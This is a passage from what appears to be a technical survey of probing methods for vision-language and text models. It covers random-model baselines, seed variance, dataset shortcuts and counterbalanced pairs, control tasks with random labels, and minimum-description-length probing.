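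A randomly initialized model shows how much a probe can recover when the model itself has had no training. In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (2020), Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues found that probes on a random BERT scored about 84 on parts of speech, compared with 97.5 for the pre-trained one, and 39 on relations between entities, compared with 79.5. A pre-trained score of 85 would therefore be barely above the random baseline on parts of speech but far above it on relations. For image encoders, *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) uses five random initializations of DINOv3 and tests probes trained on pictures in one drawing style on pictures in another. With the trained encoder, the probes' predictions correlated with the true values at 0.38 and 0.53 in the two directions between styles, compared with 0.10 or less with the random ones.

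Giving the random model the same fine-tuning as the pre-trained one is a different test, which shows whether fine-tuning builds on pre-training or whether the model can learn everything from the fine-tuning data. In *Identifying the Limits of Cross-Domain Knowledge Transfer for Pretrained Models* (2021), random and pre-trained BERTs labelled the words of scrambled text about equally well after fine-tuning, so pre-training had contributed little to that task.

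Parts of the model that stay frozen can be used to check the measurement. If a stage leaves the image encoder frozen, as in a fine-tuning study of Qwen3-VL described later, any change in the encoder's probe score points to a mistake in the pipeline or to randomness in the probe's training. But a frozen part's activations can still change if its inputs change. When LLaVA's alignment stage trains the connector, the frozen language model receives different vectors for the same picture, so its activations change. Only its activations for pure text must stay the same.

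Finally, the fine-tuning data may contain the probe's images. VQAv2 and several other common datasets take their images from COCO. Most of the images in Li and colleagues' object-name and attribute tasks also come from COCO, by way of Visual Genome. OFA's attribute score rose by 1.4 points after fine-tuning on VQAv2, and some of that gain could come from questions about images that are also in the probing data. Overlap doesn't always raise scores. PartImageNet, the source of the part-outlining task, consists of ImageNet pictures, yet fine-tuning on ImageNet lowered OFA's score on that task by 4.5 points. *Multimodal Pretraining Unmasked* removed from its pre-training data any image that also appeared in the test sets of common tasks. A researcher who can't retrain the model can still score the overlapping and the new images separately.

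New images should probably include some that resemble the fine-tuning data. Merchant and colleagues found that fine-tuning changed BERT's activations much more for text like that in the fine-tuning set than for Wikipedia sentences. Training examples and unseen examples from the same source gave similar results, so memorization of particular examples doesn't explain the difference. Probing only with images unlike the fine-tuning data could therefore understate how much a fine-tuning stage changed the model.

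### Seeds and the choice of moment

Training the same model twice gives slightly different results, because the random seed affects the order of the data and the starting values of any new weights. Merchant and colleagues report that their probe scores varied by about 0.5 points between runs of the probe, 0.7 between fine-tuning runs from one checkpoint, and 1.0 between pre-training runs. A comparison has to allow for the first two kinds of variation if the claim is about one pre-trained model, and for all three if it is about the training recipe in general.

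Multimodal models vary at least as much, although the evidence comes from task scores, not probes. *Multimodal Pretraining Unmasked* covers five models, each fine-tuned ten times on two tasks. A model's best and worst runs often differed by a point or more. Repeating the pre-training ten times also changed scores by more than a point on several tasks. LXMERT's first run, which was used in the main comparison, was its worst.

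It helps to check what a seed changes. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026) reports results for LLaVA-style models over three seeds, but all three runs used the training data in the same order, so the paper describes the spread in its results as a lower bound. According to earlier work summarized in *All Roads Lead to Rome?* (2023), data order and starting weights contribute about equally to the variation between fine-tuned BERTs. If that also holds for LLaVA, the spread across the three seeds leaves out about half of the variance.

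Results also depend on when in training the checkpoint was saved. Bugliarello and colleagues tested ALBEF and X-VLM every 10,000 steps during 200,000 steps of pre-training, using the models' own judgments of whether an image and a text match. The models got steadily better at finding images by caption and, on one benchmark, at understanding spatial relations. Their counting got worse after an early peak, and their ability to work out what a pronoun refers to fluctuated throughout. For a skill like counting, the final checkpoint could make pre-training look less useful than an early one would. Picking the best checkpoint afterwards doesn't solve this, because for many spatial relations the fluctuations on one half of a benchmark didn't match those on the other half. Probing several checkpoints near the end of each stage would show whether a difference is larger than these fluctuations.

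### What fine-tuning did to text models

Most of these methods come from research on BERT around 2020. Merchant and colleagues fine-tuned it on three tasks and trained new probes for eight linguistic properties. Most scores fell slightly, by up to 2.9 points, and the largest gain was 4.4 points, for recognizing types of phrase after fine-tuning on grammatical parsing. They describe the effects as comparable to the variation between fine-tuning runs, which fits most of the results, though the 2.9-point drop is about four times that variation. Even that drop is small compared with the gap between the pre-trained and random models, so their main conclusion that fine-tuning did not erase what BERT had learned about language still holds. They also found that the top layers changed most. Mosbach and colleagues reached similar conclusions in the same year, according to Zhou and Srikumar.

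Zhou and Srikumar then showed that the fine-tuning task can raise or lower a probe score. They probed for the function of prepositions, such as whether "in" expresses a time or a place. The pre-trained BERT scored 87.8 percent. Fine-tuning on the same task raised this to 89.6, and on a closely related task to 88.5. Fine-tuning on part-of-speech tagging lowered it to 83.2, as they had predicted, because tagging trains the model to treat all prepositions alike. The effect of fine-tuning on a probe score therefore depends on how the fine-tuning task relates to what the probe tests.

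Later work supports the finding that most information survives fine-tuning, and Tsatsos's results extend it to much larger models and heavier training. The location of the change is less settled. In two models with a checkpoint for every training stage, Laubrock combined the lower layers of one checkpoint with the upper layers of another. The weights responsible for the change were in the early layers for judgments about AI-written text and in the middle layers for judgments about negated statements. Merchant and colleagues had measured where activations differ most, but the responsible weights may be in earlier layers, because a small early change can grow from layer to layer. A comparison limited to the last few layers could detect such a change without showing where it began.

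## Finding and removing shortcuts in the probing data

Even when the two checkpoints are well matched, a shortcut in the probing data can make the comparison misleading. Fine-tuning can raise the probe's score just by making a cue such as the word "banana" easier to decode. A shortcut can also hide an improvement, because if it already lets the probe score 100 percent before fine-tuning, the score can't rise afterward.

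### Six common shortcuts

- Language priors: the text makes one answer likely. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set" to Expose Exploitable Non-Visual Shortcuts*, found that "2" is the answer to more than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench, a set of questions about videos of indoor scenes.
- Image-only cues: the image predicts the label whatever the text says. Some datasets ask which of two images fits a caption, but take the right one from a camera and the wrong one from an image generator. According to Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025), who audited 17 datasets in *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, the generated images are easy to spot.
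- Object co-occurrence: a probe for "riding" can succeed by detecting a person and a horse, because most pictures with both show someone riding.
- Fixed position: if the object in question is always at the bottom right, a probe can read that corner without finding the object.
- Implausible wording: a program that swaps words to make false captions produces sentences such as "The grass is eating the horse", an example in *SugarCrepe* by Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023). Nobody needs the picture to reject it.
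- Local patch features: a probe that reads one small patch of an image can report the patch's colour without checking which object the patch belongs to.

Language priors come from either general knowledge or patterns in a dataset. A model can estimate the height of a refrigerator from what it learned about appliances in pre-training, but it can learn that "2" is usually the right answer only from VSI-Bench or similar data. Brown and colleagues call the first a knowledge-based shortcut and the second a statistical shortcut. A probe learns statistical shortcuts during its own training, so even a model that has never encountered the dataset can get a high probe score.

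### Tests for shortcuts

The simplest test for a language prior is to remove the image and train the same probe on the activations for the text alone. But a model trained on image-text pairs may behave oddly without an image, so the probe could score low even when the text is enough to predict the answer. Training a text-only model such as BERT on the captions avoids this problem, and measures what the captions contain instead of what one multimodal model extracts from them.

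It is less reliable to make the reverse comparison and attribute a multimodal model's entire gain over a text-only model to the images. Sim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can VLMs Actually See and Read?*, a survey of models that neglect one of their inputs, that connecting an image encoder adds trainable parameters, which can raise performance even if the images are irrelevant.

An image-only test removes the text or uses the same prompt for every item. For a probe that predicts the shape of an object in a picture, a high image-only score is the desired result. A high score reveals a shortcut only if the label depends on both the image and the text, such as whether a caption is true of its image.

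Mismatched pairs, which Farah used as a baseline, keep both inputs normal, but the result depends on how the researcher picks the substitute images. Suppose a probe has to predict whether a car is red or blue, half the cars are each colour, and the researcher swaps the photographs but keeps the original labels. A probe that relies only on the image drops to 50 percent accuracy if the substitutes are random, and to 0 if they always show the other colour. A probe that relies only on the text scores the same as before. Researchers can also shuffle either input. Sim and colleagues describe the Perceptual Score, which shuffles one modality across the test items and records how far accuracy falls.

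A probe trained on matched pairs may ignore a usable text cue because the image is more reliable. Training a second probe on mismatched pairs, in which each text keeps its original label, shows how much the text could contribute. The second probe is particularly useful for comparing stages, because fine-tuning may change which cue the first probe uses.

To identify the cue, which none of these tests does, researchers can train a simple classifier on surface features such as caption length, object names or average image brightness. Brown and colleagues used a random forest, which combines many decision trees. On VSI-Bench questions about an object's size, the average size of that kind of object accounted for 97 percent of the forest's feature importance. Dishwashers, for example, hardly vary in size, so a designer could drop questions about them or look for dishwashers of unusual sizes.

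Such features can leak the answers they are supposed to predict. Brown and colleagues suggest shuffling the labels of the test items and recomputing the features. If any test item's features change, they depended on its label.

### Training on the test set

The usual blind test gives a finished model the questions without the images. This shows what the model can already answer, but a probe also learns from the dataset it is tested on. The proposal by Brown and colleagues comes closer to what a probe does. They split a benchmark's questions into five parts, fine-tuned the language model Qwen2-7B on the text and answers of four parts, and tested it on the fifth. They repeated this until every question had served as a test question once. The model never received an image. (The gains below come from unrounded scores.)

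| Benchmark | Before training on the test set | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

The two benchmarks with large gains use questions generated from templates. On multiple-choice questions, the untrained model scored about the same on VSI-Bench (25.5) and MMStar (24.2), but training added 13.6 points on VSI-Bench and only 5.4 on MMStar, whose designers had tried to keep only questions that need the image. An ordinary blind test would have missed this difference. MMMU has the opposite problem. The language model learned almost nothing from its questions, yet GPT-4o answered 52.3 percent of the multiple-choice ones correctly without the images, probably from general knowledge.

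Brown and colleagues also tested LLaVA-Video-7B, a video model, before and after fine-tuning it on 10,000 new questions made with VSI-Bench's templates. Its score rose from 36.7 to 57.1 with the video, and from 25.9 to 44.7 without it (the blind baseline). Because the model gained almost 19 points without the video, the 20-point gain with it shouldn't all be credited to better spatial reasoning. Detecting this requires running the blind baseline both before and after fine-tuning.

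The data split also affects scores. If several questions concern the same room, a random split puts some in training and others in testing. Keeping each room's questions together lowered the random forest's score on VSI-Bench from 43.0 to 38.8, but the language model's gain fell only from 17.9 to 17.0. Probing items that share an image should likewise all go in either the training set or the test set.

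Once the shortcuts are known, a designer can delete the questions that depend on them most. Brown and colleagues used hand-written filters to remove 54 percent of the questions in VSI-Bench. The fine-tuned video model's blind score dropped by 12.7 points and its score with video by 8.4, so the gap between them widened from 12.4 to 16.7. Deleting the same number of questions at random left the gap at 12.4. But the blind score was still 32.0, compared with 20.3 for the model before fine-tuning, so many shortcuts remained. The filters also removed 86 percent of one type of direction question and 2 percent of an easier type, which changes what the average score measures.

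A small gain from training on the test set doesn't prove that a dataset is free of shortcuts. A stronger language model might find more patterns, and no text-only test can detect a shortcut that involves the image.

### Balancing words and objects

A designer can balance the labels for each word or object instead of deleting items. If a third of the bananas in a colour dataset are yellow, a third green and a third brown, the word "banana" no longer helps a probe predict the colour.

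Even when no single word in a question predicts the answer, a combination of words still can. Some of CV-Bench's questions ask which of two objects is closer to the camera. Brown and colleagues found that "books" was the right answer to 60 of the 64 that mentioned books, while "bookcase" was never right in the 42 that mentioned one. Suppose a designer rebalances the data with equal numbers of three kinds of pictures, one with books closer than a lamp, one with a lamp closer than a chair, and one with a chair closer than books. Each object is now the right answer half the time, but the two objects named in a question still determine its answer, so it can be answered without the picture.

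There may also not be enough pictures to balance the data. Photographs of blue strawberries are rare, and recoloring an ordinary strawberry may add an image-only cue. An alternative is to keep the natural imbalance and test the probe on objects missing from its training data. The probe then can't succeed by memorizing that bananas are yellow, though it can still learn that fruit is rarely grey.

### Minimal pairs

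A minimal pair is two items that differ in a single respect, so only that difference can distinguish them. *Probing Image–Language Transformers for Verb Understanding* (Hendricks and Nematzadeh, 2021) introduces SVO-Probes, a dataset that pairs each sentence with images that differ in the subject, verb or object. For example, a sentence about a girl lying on the grass might come with one photograph of a girl lying on the grass and another of a girl sitting on it. Because the sentence is the same for both images, the wording alone is not enough to identify the matching one.

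The dataset has about 48,000 image-sentence pairs and 421 verbs. Hendricks and Nematzadeh tested how well each model could predict whether an image and a sentence match, a task it had learned in pre-training, so they trained no probe. About 36,000 of the pairs are mismatched, so a model that always predicted "no match" would be right 75 percent of the time. To avoid rewarding this, they gave equal weight to accuracy on matching and mismatched pairs.

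Their main model, which resembles the dual-stream models of the period, was right on 93.8 percent of matching pairs but only 34.8 percent of mismatched ones. It mainly erred by answering "match" too readily. When they trained the same architecture on COCO's hand-written captions instead of captions from the web, it was right on 75.2 percent of matching pairs and 60.9 percent of mismatched ones. A researcher who looked only at mismatched pairs would see a 26-point improvement, but the equally weighted average rose by less than 4 points.

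The model correctly rejected 27.8 percent of images when only the verb was wrong, compared with 39.5 percent for a wrong subject and 52.4 percent for a wrong object. The substitute subjects were closer in meaning to the originals than the substitute objects were. Hendricks and Nematzadeh think this explains part of the gap between subjects and objects, so the model didn't necessarily know more about objects. Comparing one property across two checkpoints avoids this problem because the substitutes stay the same.

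The photographs in a pair came from an image search, so they differ in more than the action the verb describes. The girl sitting on the grass may be a different girl, photographed from further away. Annotators also wrote each sentence to fit the matching image, adjusting details such as whether "child" should be "children". So a model could sometimes reject the non-matching image because it shows the wrong number of people.

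### Counterbalanced pairs

In SVO-Probes, nothing guarantees that each image is the right one as often as the wrong one. A probe trained on the dataset could learn which kinds of pictures tend to be wrong. Nikolaus, Salin and colleagues (2022) closed both the text-only and the image-only route in *Do Vision-and-Language Transformers Learn Grounded Predicate-Noun Dependencies?* by using two images with two sentences:

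| | "A girl is sitting" | "A man is sitting" |
|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | True | False |
| Image 2 | False | True |

Each sentence is true of one image and false of the other, and each image has one true sentence and one false one. A probe that labels the four combinations as true or false therefore cannot score above 50 percent using only the text or only the image.

Nikolaus and colleagues scored the pre-trained models more strictly, giving credit for a pair only if the model preferred the right sentence for both images. Random guessing succeeds 25 percent of the time, but a model that always prefers the same sentence is right for only one of the two images, so it scores zero. A score below 25 percent may therefore indicate that the model relies on the text.

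Even with counterbalanced data, a model can match words to objects without working out how the objects are related. For the sentence "A man is wearing glasses", it might check only for a man and for glasses. To block this, Nikolaus and colleagues chose images that contain everything mentioned in the false sentence. For example, a man wears a hat while a woman next to him wears glasses. They also cropped each image to the person in question, which usually removed the distractor.

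| Model | Full image | Cropped image |
|---|---|---|
| LXMERT | 57% | 69% |
| UNITER | 54% | 64% |
| ViLT | 40% | 75% |
| ViLBERT | 28% | 66% |
| CLIP | 20% | 59% |

ViLBERT is near chance on the full images but gets two thirds of the cropped pairs right, so a dataset without distractors would have made it look slightly better than UNITER. Some of the improvement may come from cropping making the person larger. A human annotator got all 500 sampled items right with the full images.

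Nikolaus and colleagues selected the final 2,584 items by hand because Open Images, the source of the photographs, has incomplete labels. A woman without the label "sitting" may well be sitting. Anyone who trains a probe on such data also has to keep both halves of a pair together in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise a probe that memorizes "A girl is sitting" as the right answer in training will get the other half wrong in testing, and its score may fall below chance for reasons unrelated to the model.

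### Removing the cue from the image

Some probing questions require removing a cue from the picture itself. Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026), in *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*, tested whether image encoders link objects to their typical, or canonical, colours. A linear probe that predicts "yellow" from an ordinary picture of a banana may only be detecting yellow pixels, so they converted the pictures to grayscale. They then equalized the histogram, which spreads each picture's brightness over the full range, so that an object's paleness is a weaker clue to its colour.

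The dataset has 708 kinds of objects, up to five pictures of each, and ten colours. The test set contained only kinds of objects that the probe had not been trained on. For the base version of DINOv2, an encoder trained without any text, the probe's accuracy at the best layer was 77.0 percent in colour, 48.6 percent in grayscale and 43.8 percent after equalization. Always predicting white, the most common colour, gives 14.0 percent. Grayscale conversion alone would have left about five points of accuracy that depended on brightness.

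To check for leftover colour, Chen and colleagues also converted recoloured pictures, such as a blue strawberry, to grayscale. Probes on these images couldn't recover the blue but still predicted the canonical colour well above the baseline. For the full multimodal models, they added a blank-image baseline, which scored close to always picking the most common colour. If the prompt was the same for every object, the blank inputs were identical and no other result was possible, so this baseline rules out less than the recolouring does.

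Shape and texture remain, and they reveal what kind of object is in the picture. Chen and colleagues don't regard this as a confound, because a canonical colour belongs to a kind of object, so one would know it by recognizing the object. The same cue would be a shortcut in a test of whether a model perceives colour.

The probe might also learn a coarser shortcut, that leafy things are green and metal things are grey, without the encoder linking any particular object to its colour. At the later layers of four of the five encoders, the colour probe's predictions matched the canonical colour of whatever object a second probe recognized in roughly 55 to 65 percent of cases. That supports a link to object identity, but two probes that both respond to leaves would also tend to agree. Holding out whole categories, such as all plants, would be a harder test.

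The three datasets block shortcuts in different places, which affects how well each suits a comparison before and after fine-tuning. SVO-Probes and the counterbalanced pairs were designed to test a model's own matching judgments, so a rise in score after fine-tuning could come from a better output layer. The grayscale pictures are used with a probe, which can detect a change in the activations even if the model's answers stay the same. But because the probe learns from the dataset, the choice of held-out objects matters far more than with the other two.

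### Synthetic diagrams and the "absent" label

Probing data can contain shortcuts even when researchers draw the images themselves and can control the colour, position and frequency of everything in them. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues, 2026) reports a shortcut in its own diagrams, which have five nodes, each marked with a letter, and arrows between some of the nodes. The researchers probed Qwen3-VL and three other models for eleven properties, including the colour of node A and the direction of the arrow between A and B.

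For each layer, they trained one linear probe on the activations at all image patches, then measured its accuracy separately at each patch. Node positions were random in the training diagrams, so the probe couldn't learn where A usually is. In each test set, every node stayed in one place, so they could map accuracy across the image. In pilot experiments, the probe for A's colour reached 100 percent accuracy at some patches.

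It had only learned to report the colour at the patch. Suppose each node has one of eight colours, chosen independently, and the probe is reading a red patch. There is a one-in-five chance that the patch belongs to A, in which case A is certainly red. If the patch belongs to another node, A is red one time in eight. The overall probability that A is red is therefore

1/5 + 4/5 × 1/8 = 0.30

while each of the other seven colours has a probability of 4/5 × 1/8 = 0.10. "Red" is the best prediction, even for a probe that can't tell A from the other nodes. In a test set where A always sits at the same place, this rule is right every time at A's patches. Random positions in training had not prevented it.

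Yoshida and colleagues solved the problem by adding an equal number of diagrams without a node A, with "absent" as the correct answer. Red patches are just as common in those diagrams, so the probabilities change:

| What the activation reveals at a red patch | "Red" | Each other colour | "Absent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only, original training data | 30% | 10% | Not an option |
| Colour only, with the added diagrams | 15% | 5% | 50% |
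| Colour, and that the node is A | 100% | 0% | 0% |

A probe that can read only the local colour now does best by always predicting "absent". In this simplified example, the added diagrams would need to make up just over 23 percent of the training data for this to happen. Since every test diagram contains A, the probe's accuracy falls to zero at the patches where it used to be 100 percent. To do better, it needs activations that also carry the node's identity. A linear probe can combine colour and identity by, for instance, adding one point to "red" for a red patch and one point to every colour for the letter A, while giving "absent" a constant 1.5 points. It then predicts "red" at a red node A, where "red" scores two points, and "absent" at any other red node, where "red" scores only one.

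According to Yoshida and colleagues, this resolved the problem in their experiments. When they moved A from the bottom right to the left, the patches with high accuracy moved too, as they should. In principle, a probe could still use a shortcut, because attention can spread the information that an A exists somewhere to every patch. The probe could then predict "absent" when there is no A, and otherwise report the local colour as before. Training examples in which A is present but the probe must answer "not A" at the patches of other nodes would prevent this.

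The shortcut would have been especially harmful when comparing training stages, because a researcher who saw probes score 100 percent both before and after a stage could easily conclude that the stage had added nothing. Yoshida and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-VL and intervened on its activations, as later sections describe, and both experiments depend on probes that find the right node.

### New shortcuts in control datasets

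A control dataset can remove one shortcut and introduce another. SugarCrepe was built to fix a shortcut in several earlier datasets, which tested whether a model could pick an image's true caption over a similarly worded false one. Most of the false captions in those datasets came from simple rules. Hsieh and colleagues tried two text-only models on them, one that rates how plausible a sentence is and one that checks grammar. By choosing the caption with the higher rating, without seeing the image, these models matched or beat the best of 17 CLIP models on nine of ten tasks.

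Hsieh and colleagues had ChatGPT write more natural false captions for COCO images, and checked by hand that they were false. For each item, they then computed how much higher each blind model rated the true caption than the false one. If the true caption led by a given amount in more items than the false caption did, they discarded the surplus items. On the remaining 7,512 items, both blind models scored between 49 and 50 percent, which is chance.

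The repair greatly changed the apparent effect of a training stage. One popular method fine-tunes CLIP on false captions as well as true ones. Hsieh and colleagues compared it with ordinary fine-tuning on the same COCO data, using false captions in which one word had been replaced:

| Test captions | Ordinary fine-tuning | With false captions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made by rules | 77.1% | 94.5% | +17.5 |
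| SugarCrepe | 84.8% | 88.3% | +3.5 |

Most of the apparent benefit disappeared with the better test captions. Hsieh and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuned models had learned to recognize the artefacts of rule-made captions. The gains were largest when the training and test captions came from the same rule, which fits this conclusion.

Two years later, Udandarao and colleagues found new shortcuts in SugarCrepe. They trained a captioning model, fine-tuned it on COCO, and used it to pick the more probable caption without the image. It got 82.4 percent right, while CLIP got 72.9 percent with the image. Some of SugarCrepe's false captions add an object or attribute to the true one, which makes them longer. Shorter captions tend to have a higher total probability, so a general language model that picked the caption with the higher total got 92 to 94 percent of these right.

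The filtering removed only the cues that its two blind models could detect. The grammar model used as a filter scored 52.7 percent, but a closely related model scored 68.5 percent and a larger language model scored 79.5 percent. Udandarao and colleagues say the problem arose because people wrote the true captions and ChatGPT wrote the false ones. They recommend taking both from the same source and testing several images and captions together, much as in the counterbalanced pairs.

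A high blind score shows that a shortcut exists, but a given model may not use it. CLIP scored well above the blind captioner when the false caption was made by replacing an object (90.9 percent against 71.6), so it must have used the image on those captions. A probe trained on SugarCrepe would have more opportunity than CLIP to exploit the shortcut, because it would train on thousands of captions labelled true or false.

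### Whether synthetic results carry over

Drawing every image from scratch gives the most control, but the results may not generalize well to natural images. Multimodal models learn mostly from photographs, web pages and documents. A probe could score low on coloured circles because the style is unfamiliar to the model, or high because a circle is easy to find on a white background. A training stage might also improve how the model represents photographs without affecting how it represents drawings.

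Yoshida and colleagues repeated their experiments on flowcharts from an existing dataset, which have text in the nodes and a conventional layout. Some results were similar. Qwen3-VL named a node's colour correctly 95.3 percent of the time, compared with 95.5 percent on the synthetic diagrams, and the probes again detected information about single nodes near those nodes.

The results for arrows were different. The model correctly judged whether two nodes were connected 81.2 percent of the time on the synthetic diagrams but only 53.0 percent on the flowcharts, where guessing gives 50. Probes of the vision encoder, however, did better on the flowcharts, where all properties of arrows exceeded the threshold for success, than on the synthetic diagrams, where most stayed below it. Yoshida and colleagues suggest that the text in the nodes, the higher resolution or the more varied layouts could be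 responsible.

The probes may also have learned a new shortcut. For most properties, the training data came from editing ten flowcharts and the test data from editing one, and the question was always about the nodes "Return True" and "End". Software redraws the chart after each edit, so adding or reversing an arrow could shift other parts of the picture in ways that predict the label. The threshold was also low, because it equalled chance while the reported score came from the best patch in each test set. With 200 test diagrams and two possible answers, the accuracy of a probe that guesses has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points at each patch, so the best of several hundred patches will probably score above 50 percent by luck.

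The replication therefore supports the synthetic results for nodes much better than for arrows. It also can't settle the objection about natural images, because the flowcharts are computer drawings with edited colours and connections, and Yoshida and colleagues make no claim about real diagrams in general. Researchers still have to probe photographs to learn how a stage changed the representation of photographs. If the score rises on both the synthetic scenes and a counterbalanced set of photographs, a shortcut is a less likely explanation, since the two sets would have to share it.

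## Checking that the score does not come from the probe

Even when a probing dataset has no shortcuts, the probe may learn the task from its own training examples, and further training of the model can make that easier. Researchers measure this by training the probe on a control task with random labels.

### How a control task works

Hewitt and Liang built their main control task for part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe reads the activations for one word in a sentence and picks one of 45 tags, such as "adjective". The procedure has four steps:

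1. List every distinct word in the corpus.
2. Draw a random tag for each word, with the tags as frequent as in the real data.
3. Relabel the corpus so that every occurrence of a word carries its random tag, whatever the sentence.
4. Train the same kind of probe on the same activations with the new labels, and subtract its test accuracy from the accuracy on the real tags to get the selectivity.

If "walk" is randomly assigned the adjective tag, it keeps that tag in every sentence. A probe that memorises the tag in training can then label "walk" correctly in the test sentences. The control score therefore shows how well the probe can recognise words and memorise a separate tag for each. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) still uses this procedure.

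Three of Hewitt and Liang's probes were almost equally accurate on the real tags:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probe with the highest accuracy on the real task is also the one that could have memorised nearly everything. Hewitt and Liang conclude that probes with hundreds of hidden units are too large for this task. The nonlinear probe that Sheta and colleagues used on image-text models had 512. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a probe during training, was the usual remedy but did not reliably help. Smaller hidden layers, fewer training examples and a penalty on large weights helped, but only at some settings.

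Low selectivity shows that a probe could have memorised the real task, but doesn't prove that it did. Pimentel and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, also object that the control task is odd. In real English, "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag. The ideal probe for such a task memorises each word's tag and guesses the most common tag for new words, which is not what tagging real sentences requires.

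*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that activations can't help with random labels. Its probe is a learned prompt that gets a language model to name the tag itself. The probe scored 74.48 percent on random tags, less than 20 points below its score on real ones. By selectivity, it was the worst of the probes compared, although another test in the same paper suggested the opposite.

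Activations can help a probe learn the control task, as Hewitt and Liang's comparison of two ELMo layers showed. The control score therefore depends on the model as well as the probe, so a researcher comparing two checkpoints has to run the control task on both.

### Description length

Accuracy also doesn't measure how much effort the probe needed. A probe can reach the same score on two checkpoints even if it needs only a simple rule and a few examples on one, but a complicated rule and thousands of examples on the other. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed measuring this effort in bits.

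Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as short a message as possible. If a probe assigns probability p to the correct label, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits. This is close to zero when p is near 1, and one bit when p is 0.5. Bob needs the same probe to decode the message, so the total must also include the bits needed to describe the probe.

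The online code does this without sending the probe. Alice sends a first block of labels at full price, and both of them train the same probe on it. They use that probe to encode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until Bob has all the labels. The total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁), summed over i = 1 to S − 1

where K is the number of possible labels, tᵢ is the number of labels sent after block i, S is the number of blocks, and pᵢ is the probability that the probe trained on the first tᵢ examples gives to the next block. Voita and Titov began with 0.1 percent of the data and roughly doubled the amount each time.

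Suppose a researcher has 800 pictures of objects that are either red or blue. Without a probe, the labels take 800 bits. With blocks of 100, 100, 200 and 400, the cost at two checkpoints might be:

| Block | Probability of the right label, before | Bits | Probability of the right label, after | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 | 0.50 | 100 | 0.50 | 100 |
| Next 100 | 0.60 | 74 | 0.80 | 32 |
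| Next 200 | 0.75 | 83 | 0.90 | 30 |
| Last 400 | 0.95 | 30 | 0.95 | 30 |
| Total | | 286 | | 192 |

The probe reaches the same final score at both checkpoints, so comparing final scores would show no effect. But the description length falls by a third, because after the training stage the probe needs fewer examples to reach that score.

Voita and Titov also used a variational code, which charges for the probe directly:

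L = KL(β‖α) − E[Σ log₂ p(label | activation)]

Here α is a distribution over the probe's weights, fixed before training, and β is the distribution learned in training. The KL term measures how much β differs from α, and E is the average over weights drawn from β. Weights that don't need to be specified precisely add little to the KL term, so a simple rule gives a shorter code. The two codes gave similar results, but the online code is easier to use because it needs only an ordinary probe trained several times.

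They tested both on Hewitt and Liang's task, with a probe that had two hidden layers. These are the results for the online code:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Kilobits, real tags | Kilobits, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, yet encoding the random tags took 1.7 times as many bits. Voita and Titov also report that description lengths stayed stable across ten probe settings, while accuracies did not.

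The control task is still needed when probes are scored by description length. The real tags take fewer bits at layer 1 than at layer 2, which makes layer 1 look better. But Hewitt and Liang's selectivity favours layer 2, and so does the ratio of random to real description length, which is 6.2 at layer 2 and 5.4 at layer 1. A short code for the real labels can partly reflect word identity, so a comparison before and after fine-tuning should report description lengths for both the real and the random labels.

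### Whether a stage can add information

Pimentel and colleagues raised a more basic objection. A model computes its activations h from its input x, so by a standard theorem of information theory

I(y; h) ≤ I(y; x)

where I is mutual information, the average number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. The limit that applied to the blocks of ResNet-50 thus applies to any layer and any label y. Hewitt and Liang make a related point, that if a representation loses nothing, a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it. Taken literally, then, a search for the information that a stage "added" looks misguided.

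However, the bound compares each checkpoint with the input, not the two checkpoints with each other. A layer can hold more information after fine-tuning than before, for example if it now keeps an object's position that it used to discard. But a rise in a linear probe's score doesn't show that this happened, since fine-tuning may only have rearranged information the layer already held.

The usual reply is that probes measure how easy a property is to extract. Voita and Titov accept the bound, since on average a probe can't save more bits in encoding the labels than the mutual information. But the mutual information doesn't determine how complex the probe has to be or how many examples it needs, and their measure accounts for both. Barez and colleagues describe this as a move from asking whether a property can be extracted to asking how easily it can be extracted.

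This seems a good answer, as long as researchers conclude only that information became easier or harder for a particular kind of probe to extract. If fine-tuning turns a linear encoding of colour into a nonlinear one, a linear probe's score falls even though no information has disappeared. A higher score can support the claim that colour became easier for a linear probe to extract, but usually not the claim that the model gained information about colour.

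### Random labels in image-text studies

Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, wanted to know where image-text models lose visual information. They trained linear probes on three "spaces": the output of the vision encoder (visual), the output of the connector (projection) and the output of the language model (response). As a control they shuffled the labels among the images. They studied seven models but report control scores for only one, LLaVA-NEXT. Each cell gives the accuracy in percent with real labels, then with shuffled ones:

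| Task | Visual | Projection | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common objects | 97.3 / 10.4 | 96.6 / 10.6 | 94.1 / 15.5 |
| Dog breeds | 90.4 / 4.7 | 87.2 / 6.1 | 37.5 / 4.9 |
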